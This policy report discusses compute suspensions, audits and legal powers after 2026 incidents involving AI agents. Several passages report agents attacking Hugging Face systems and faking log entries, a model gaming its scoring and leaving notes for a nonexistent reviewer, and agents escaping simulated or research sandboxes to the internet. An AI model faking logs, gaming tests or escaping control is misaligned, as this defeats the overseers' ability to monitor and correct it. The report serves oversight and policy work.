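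Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, although they caught no instance of it. Auditors could use another developer's model instead, but OpenAI is unlikely to want its transcripts on a rival's servers, so a regulator may need to arrange secure computers for the analysis.

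The investigation was only partly independent because OpenAI controlled parts of it. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI had invited them, and they needed its agreement on every question. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although its private copy of the report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could publish a statement on whether the redactions mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

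Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Their admission is a good argument for compulsory audits, because an auditor with a legal right to enter does not depend on being invited back.

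METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The company later told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified this, and a regulator would want it verified before lifting a suspension.

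### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
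|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
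| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on every request for further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. After an incident, the full report ought to go to the regulator as well, since a board committee cannot be neutral about whether its own company should be allowed to restart.

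The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is a serious limitation. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under the same terms Transluce could not have published its findings about that model.

Apollo's terms are better on redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it called essential to the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can still withhold material at the outset for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch.

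The agreement treats conversations with employees differently, through a procedure called attestation. According to the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information that rests on such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this procedure, because employees can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But some facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer told an assessor that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it.

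Critics quickly compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and had given each of them different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its description of the terms largely matches what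 the assessors have published. Transluce said that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Developers also have a legitimate concern that an evaluator who has seen a company's training methods could reveal them to a competitor. But the critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee, and it described the November pilot as a first step.

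An auditor working under a suspension order would need access to everything connected with the incident. That includes Slack messages from the weeks in question, which are the most likely place to find out who knew about the incident and when. The auditor would not need to browse the whole company for months, and the access it would need is different from what either side is arguing about.

OpenAI's programme was not designed for that purpose. Transluce is assessing whether the company's tests are adequate, and Apollo and METR are looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI may have missed. Goodfire's work looks closer to technical help for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will investigate a particular breach, and Mowshowitz points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their reports may well be valuable, but a regulator could not lift a suspension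 based on them.

### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. House Democrats later took up their case. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property, and the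 researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before passing them on, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

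OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an internal investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter discussed, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

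Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in how their departure looks. But the effect on an audit doesn't depend much on who is right. METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers in August and found many of them forthcoming. An employee who now receives the same request knows that the last person to manage such conversations lost his job and says nobody told him which conversation was the problem. A cautious employee would say less, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds.

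A suspension order could deal with much of this in a paragraph. It could provide that answering the auditor's questions never breaches a confidentiality agreement, prohibit retaliation, and bind the auditor to secrecy. Companies would then have less reason to fear leaks, and employees wouldn't have to guess what they were allowed to say.

### Audits in the White House Accord and state law

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether it works, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

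Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls operate properly, which is close to a compliance audit. An auditor could find that every control worked as designed without considering whether the design was any good. The law firm describes no requirement to conduct an audit after an incident or to send the results to a public authority. The accord is also voluntary, and its text on legislation only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently choose its auditors, negotiate their scope and still consider itself to be meeting its commitments.

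Illinois has gone further with SB 315, and Crowell & Moring single out the state for requiring safety audits where others have concentrated on published safety plans and incident reports. A legal duty means a developer can't choose to have no auditor. After an incident, an auditor that already knew the company's systems could also begin work sooner. But the same auditor might be reluctant to find that it had overlooked the weakness a year earlier. After a serious breach, a regulator would do better to appoint a new auditor and give it the old one's files.

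Another gap is that any organisation can currently call itself an AI auditor. California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would assign auditing to federally licensed bodies called independent verification organisations.

### How long an audit takes, and who could do one

The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication and did not cover the repairs. The exercise on OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks on site. An investigation and an exercise of those lengths would take about seven weeks if done one after the other, and covering the questions that the July agreement left out would add to that. For a breach as complicated as this one, two to four months seems a fair guess. A simple breach, such as one involving a single agent on a single website, might take only a few weeks to audit.

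Preparation can take as long as the audit. Nine weeks passed between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the four agreements, and Transluce's team was not due to start until December. If a regulator waited until after ordering a suspension to negotiate access, confidentiality and devices, the clusters could stand idle for two months before anybody opened a log. The regulator should settle those terms in advance and keep auditors on call. It could act on the full findings as soon as it had them, so the public version of the report can wait. METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring exercise ten weeks after it ended.

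The time needed also depends on how far the auditors can trust the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, helped develop four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator could reasonably accept a level near the bottom after an honest mistake, but would want one near the top after concealment. OpenAI's arrangements, under which the company decides what the assessors see, fall well short of that.

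Very few organisations could do the work at short notice. METR, Redwood, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have relevant skills, but they are small. Only three people worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR and Redwood were running the monitoring exercise at the same time. All five organisations have also worked with OpenAI or agreed to, so a strict rule against prior relationships would disqualify them from auditing the company that has had the most serious incidents. A milder rule would let them serve if they disclosed their past work and accepted no more from the developer for a year or two after the audit. That would hold back their research considerably, since developers control most of the access it depends on, so a regulator would probably have to pay them properly.

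The shortage would be worse if regulators halted two developers at once, which is plausible after the incidents of 2026. Both companies would need the same few dozen specialists, and whichever was second in line would keep its clusters idle until an auditor was free.

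## What a compute suspension would stop

A compute suspension can stop as little as a single training run or as much as a whole data centre. A narrower order reduces the developer's losses while it waits for an auditor, but leaves more of the danger in place and is harder for an outsider to check.

### From one training run to a data centre

Stopping one training run makes sense when the danger comes from what the model is learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview learning to game its scoring. The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began.

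Stopping a training run also stops the agents acting inside it, but not agents running elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so an order that stopped only training would not have stopped them.

A slightly broader order would cover a class of training environment, meaning the tasks, tools and scoring rules a model practises with. Anthropic has some evidence that environments strongly affect how a model behaves. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulated versions of the 2026 incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same way misbehaved as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, but the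 result is a good reason to stop training in a faulty environment quickly.

A halt of this kind does not affect models that have already learned from the environment. It also requires somebody to know which environments are faulty. When Anthropic overhauled its training in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. It has also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors. A regulator would do no better from outside. It would be easier to define the class of environments to halt by what a model can do in them, such as run code or reach a network, than by whether their tasks are flawed.

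An order could instead stop unreleased models from using tools. A language model can only produce text unless it has tools, which let it run programs and send requests to other computers. Almost every incident of 2026 depended on tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company took roughly this step straight after the Hugging Face breach. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

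But an order limited to "unreleased" models would miss the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, that took part in the Hugging Face breach with their filters off. A better order would cover any model that the developer runs without its public safeguards. That order would probably fit the 2026 incidents more closely than any other, but it wouldn't remove the model's bad tendencies, which could reappear once the model got its tools back.

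Stopping all internal use of a model goes further, because it also covers employees who use the model for ordinary work, including work on its successor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a small example. The company let some staff use a model designed for long tasks, withdrew access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding new tests and better monitoring. A halt on internal use does not prevent a thief from copying the stored weights, and it does not affect the developer's other models. It can also remove a tool the company needs for repairs.

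An order to idle a whole research cluster is appropriate when nobody can say with confidence what is running on it. OpenAI was close to that position in July, when its agents had full administrator access to one of its clusters. A list of permitted jobs gives little protection if an agent can change it. Idling the cluster stops every agent on it, including any that nobody has noticed. But the developer could still copy the model weights to another cluster and continue there, so the order would also have to prohibit moving the models or running them elsewhere.

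Closing a whole data centre, as a proposed UK power would do, adds little safety in most cases. It would stop customers' services in the same building and perhaps the work of unrelated companies, while copies of the model might remain in a data centre in another country. The main reason to close the whole site would be that the developer had lied about which machines it was using, or that the authority could not stop one cluster without stopping the others.

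### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and Anthropic once on a similar scale. All three pauses were partial. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, each company stopped only the parts of its work it could not trust, until precautions were in place.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What had to happen before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
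| OpenAI, July and August | Code execution and internet tools for advanced models in research clusters; reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tools: restored job by job. Training: two weeks. Largest run: until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that the models behaved as intended |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards |
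| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models; some hacking tests | Several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August | A new automated monitor that detects escape attempts; manual review of some environments |

In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, the company still had a significant number of jobs on hold because it had not yet moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the largest run had restarted, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

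A regulator should avoid copying the wording of the two-week training pause, which covered only models "intended for deployment". The Hugging Face attack came mostly from an internal research model, which that wording would have left out, although OpenAI had separately deactivated it. The next serious failure also involved a research model, which gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error. OpenAI may also have held back some research models in August, but the announcement did not commit it to doing so.

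The September pause was broader, and it has ended. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would mean the pause began on 20 September, but OpenAI announced it on 25 September. The full halt may have been shorter than 11 days if the company first stopped only the run in which the agent had misbehaved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to resume training the model from that run.

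OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), 22 days after it happened. When House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to keep the pause in place, training had been running again for four weeks, though OpenAI was still holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A voluntary pause can evidently end before anyone outside the company has a chance to object. A formal order would at least specify who must be told about the restart and when.

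Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, and the company says it has fixed them. It also barred the models from the internet during training. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune, the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This test is better evidence than a declaration of confidence, because OpenAI's systems could have failed it and partly did. But OpenAI designed the test and judged the result itself.

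After the August pause, OpenAI put new requirements in place and restarted its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, another agent got onto the internet. It isn't clear whether that agent belonged to the restarted run, but either way, the August repairs had not secured all of the company's training. An outside auditor might also have missed the configuration error, but would have had less reason to hurry.

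Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that the August pause was a good sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or under compulsion, rather than imposing a fixed delay. This approach suits a suspension order because eleven days could be ample to fix a faulty network setting but far too short to fix a model that has learned to deceive its monitors. The length of a suspension should depend mainly on when the developer meets the release conditions, with a time limit to stop the regulator from taking too long.

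### What a developer can recover

A halt is largely reversible because training can resume from a checkpoint. The developer loses almost no computation if the stop is planned, and only the work since the last checkpoint if it is sudden. An order to delete a model would do much more damage, since it could destroy months of training.

The developer cannot recover the time lost during a suspension. Its engineers may move to other projects, and a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. Restarting thousands of linked processors also takes some work, particularly if the auditors have required changes to the network.

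If a developer resumes from the latest checkpoint after a suspension, the model keeps any bad behavior it had already learned. Anthropic could go back three days in February because it had caught the problem early and knew roughly when it began. At OpenAI, the first sign of trouble came two months before the Hugging Face attack, and going back that far would have meant discarding a great deal of training. The release conditions should therefore specify which checkpoint the developer may resume from, or which tests a later one must pass. They should also bar the developer from deleting older checkpoints, since companies otherwise have a good reason to delete such large files.

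### Who can stop the machines

The developer is best placed to carry out a narrow order because it knows which job is running on which processors. All the pauses of 2026 worked this way. OpenAI already has a procedure for small, fast stops. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reported that the company wants to automate this for severe cases but relies on people for now.

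A regulator can't depend on the developer alone to carry out a suspension if the developer has hidden an incident or lost control of its systems. Many developers rent computers from a cloud provider, which can suspend an account or withdraw a block of processors without the developer's help. The provider knows how many machines a customer is using and for how long, but usually knows much less about what they are computing. It could therefore enforce an order to stop using a particular cluster, but would struggle to enforce one to stop using a particular kind of training environment.

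The data-centre operator, which may be yet another company, controls the building, the power and the physical network connections. It can stop all the machines without knowing what they are running. Cutting the power should be a last resort, partly because it erases the machines' working memory, which may hold evidence of what the agents were doing. Disconnecting the network would usually be a better emergency measure because it confines the agents while the investigators copy what they need.

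Where the developer, cloud provider and operator are separate companies, the most practical arrangement is for the order to bind all three. The developer would stop the specified work, the cloud provider would confirm that the relevant machines were idle, and the operator would act only if the others failed.

Shared clusters complicate a compute suspension because the same machines may train a new model and run safety tests on an old one at different times of the day. Some may also serve customers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to review its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and some needed changes first. It moved safety work to more secure systems before other research. If a company needs weeks to sort its own jobs, a regulator is unlikely to be able to sort them on the day it orders a suspension.

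The regulator could stop the whole research cluster for a few days, then let jobs resume in batches as the developer shows what each job does. The developer would have to do the explaining because it has the records. This would work poorly if the cluster also serves hospitals or other customers who cannot wait, so the regulator would need to know about such uses before it issued an order. A developer could prepare by keeping customer services on separate machines, which would also make it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach those services.

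In some cases, a regulator could instead let the work continue behind a stronger barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated on 18 November that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access, and that it cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. If auditors could confirm that the barrier worked, a regulator might permit training to continue while they investigated an incident that involved only outside access. This would be a poor choice if the agents had attacked the developer's own network, since they would still be inside it.

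### Work that should continue

An order that stopped all computing would also stop the work needed to lift it. Storage and logging systems must stay on to preserve evidence, and engineers must be able to install security fixes. The auditors need computing power too. METR and Redwood relied on one of OpenAI's models to read most of the Hugging Face transcripts, and a ban on all internal use of the company's models would have prevented that.

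Testing a repair is harder to exempt safely from a suspension. In September OpenAI found flaws in its defences by telling capable agents to attack them, apparently while its pause was still in force. An auditor would want to do the same, but such tests recreate the danger the order was meant to remove. The order could allow them on separate, disconnected machines, with the auditor present and able to stop them.

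"Safety research" is too loose a category for a general exemption. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments was safety research, and it consisted of training a model to misbehave. Much safety work also makes models more useful, for instance by teaching them to follow instructions more reliably, and a suspended company would have a strong incentive to call as much of its training as possible "safety research". It would be safer for the auditor to approve each project, with a limit on how many processors it can use.

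Customer services unrelated to the incident should normally continue also. If a public model shares the fault, the regulator can restrict that model separately.

### Checking that the work has stopped

A regulator would have three main ways to check compliance, and none works well alone. The most detailed is to read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to processors, which record what ran, where and for how long. An auditor can compare these logs with the suspension order. This is the only practical way to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted security test on the same cluster.

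Logs can be false, however. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of their entries, and a dishonest company could fake logs more skilfully. The auditor should compare the developer's logs with records that the developer does not control, such as the cloud provider's bills. The auditor also needs a legal right to see the logs. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not give Congress its logs from the July breach.

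Power use is much harder to fake if the developer doesn't own the meter. Processors training a large model run close to full power for long periods, while idle ones use far less, so a meter on the cluster's supply would quickly show whether the developer was following an order to idle the whole cluster. It would be of little use for an order that stopped only training, because permitted work can use similar amounts of electricity. It could also miss small violations. In a cluster of 100,000 processors, 1,000 would be enough to run many agents, and their power use could be hidden by ordinary variation in cooling and other equipment.

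Physical inspection can catch some of what the meter misses. Inspectors can arrive without notice, count machines, check that network cables are disconnected and seal equipment that should stay off. But they cannot tell what a running processor is computing by looking at it.

To check whether the logs describe a job accurately, an auditor could load the checkpoint from which the job started and repeat a short stretch of the work. If the result closely matches the next saved checkpoint, the developer probably did what it recorded. An exact match is unlikely because large training runs produce small numerical differences each time. The auditor would need access to the data and code, and would also have to account for every processor's time, since repeating logged jobs cannot reveal a job that the developer left out of the logs.

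The largest gap in a compute suspension is hardware outside the suspended cluster. A developer that has copied its weights can rent machines from another company, perhaps abroad, while the meters at the suspended site show perfect compliance. Cloud providers could report large new purchases by a suspended company, but that would work only where the law or a contract required it. A modest number of machines could run a finished model, though not train a leading new one. Verification is therefore better at catching large training runs than at catching a few agents, which can still do serious damage.

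When a developer has reported an incident honestly, a regulator can reasonably accept a narrow suspension and check it mostly through logs. If the developer concealed the incident, idling the entire cluster has an advantage beyond safety, because outsiders can confirm that the cluster is idle without trusting the company's description of its own work.

### The cost of an idle cluster

An order idling 100,000 processors for 45 days, a limit in proposed legislation, would cost $216 million if each processor would rent for $2 an hour (100,000 × 24 hours × 45 days × $2). The $2 rate is an assumption, since rents depend on the type of processor and the length of the contract. Each additional dollar on the hourly rate would add $108 million. At $2 an hour, idling the same cluster for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would cost $52.8 million.

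This is far more than the computing for the investigation is likely to cost. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A regulator therefore has little reason to save money on the auditors' computers if better ones would end the halt a week sooner.

But developers already accept safety costs on a similar scale. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. On a cluster of 100,000 processors devoted entirely to running monitored models, the monitoring would occupy about one processor in six. At $2 per processor per hour, that would cost $292 million a year, more than the 45-day halt. A real cluster also does other work, so its monitoring bill would be smaller.

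The $216 million could be too high. It is based on all the processors sitting idle, but a developer could use many of them for exempt work or for serving customers. An owner that shuts its machines down also saves on electricity, which a rental price normally includes. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out staff pay, the auditors' fees, any compensation owed to customers, and the revenue the company loses if its next model is late. That lost revenue could easily be the largest cost.

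That last omission limits how much a narrow order can save. If the regulator stopped only a tenth of the cluster, the rent would fall to $21.6 million. But if that tenth was training the company's next main product, the order would delay the product as much as a full suspension would.

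## Powers United States authorities already have

No US statute expressly empowers an authority to stop a company from training an AI model. To impose a halt in 2026, the government would have had to look for that power in laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers.

| Existing power | Could it halt training in the US? | Could it require an audit? |
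|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Commerce Department) | Not directly | As a condition of a licence |
| Consumer protection law (Federal Trade Commission) | Only through the courts or with the company's agreement | Yes, usually in a settlement |
| Emergency economic powers (president) | Perhaps, if the threat is largely foreign and a foreigner has an interest in the property | Records and testimony, yes; outside auditors as a condition of resuming work |
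| Defense Production Act (president) | Doubtful | Records and inspections, yes; a full audit is doubtful |

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The federal government came closest to ordering a halt on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Japan Today reported that Fable 5 was open to the public with heavy safeguards and that Mythos 5, which was unrestricted, went only to a small number of partners. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality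 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about sales to China. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from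 the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review, so the department could act in a single evening.

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The administration gave its explanation later. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that they said gave access to its hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company had refused, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

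Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

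The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement completely, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic had first agreed to find and address security risks, among other things. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

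Lawyers' main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the user only sends and receives text while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

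The government could respond that access can amount to transferring the technology, because foreign developers can send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the replies, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thinks a better argument for the government is that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from getting out, which was the point in dispute.

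No court settled whether the directive exceeded the government's authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June, arguing that it did. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its own law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

People who disagree about whether AI needs more regulation also criticised the directive. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a mandatory approval regime without published criteria, imposed days after an executive order had set up a voluntary one. The libertarian Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, they should have applied to other companies' models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which made it easier to suspect that the government had singled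 the company out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the directive kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence just when they needed to.

Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. Its complaint about procedure seems justified, because the letter included instructions for applying for a licence but didn't specify what Anthropic had to fix. The company had to negotiate to find out how the restriction could end.

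### Why export controls do not reach training

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as limits on what crosses a border. Nothing crosses a border when American engineers train a model on American computers. The June directive let Anthropic keep training Fable 5's successors on all its processors. Anthropic could also have kept running Fable 5 internally, as long as only US citizens and permanent residents had access.

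The main complication is the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Model weights are the clearest example of such technology. A developer with many foreign researchers might struggle to continue a training run if those researchers could not access the weights, but this would slow the work, not necessarily stop it. Rozenshtein warns that the rule could also exclude the people best able to fix the problem.

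Export law could still support a suspension ordered under another power. A licence requirement on the weights would make it illegal to send a copy to a foreign data centre without a licence, which is one of the easier ways to get around an order that idles an American cluster.

Commerce can also attach conditions to a licence. It could bar a company from serving foreign customers until an outside auditor had reported, and a company with large overseas sales would be under strong pressure to agree to the audit. This would not work for an internal-only model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the developer does not sell it abroad.

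### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is better placed to obtain an audit. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

A developer that promised its customers close monitoring and did not provide it might well have deceived them. Unfairness would be harder to establish. In the usual data-security case, a company fails to protect its own customers' information, whereas in the 2026 incidents AI agents broke into third parties' systems. People whose data was on those systems could count as consumers, and they had no way to avoid the risk. But the FTC would struggle to show substantial injury in the Medicare and visa cases,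 where nobody has shown that any individual was harmed.

To stop a practice quickly, the FTC must ask a federal court for an injunction and have reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended about five years before the agency sued. A developer that had switched off the offending model would cite that decision. The FTC could reply that another breach was likely because the company still could not monitor its agents. A judge would be more likely to agree if the company had hidden the first breach.

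The closest thing to a compute suspension in the FTC's record is its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that the company's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for security in its stores for five years. Because Rite Aid accepted the ban, no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed it. The settlement also concerned the use of an AI system on shoppers, which is much closer to the FTC's ordinary work than a training run inside a laboratory.

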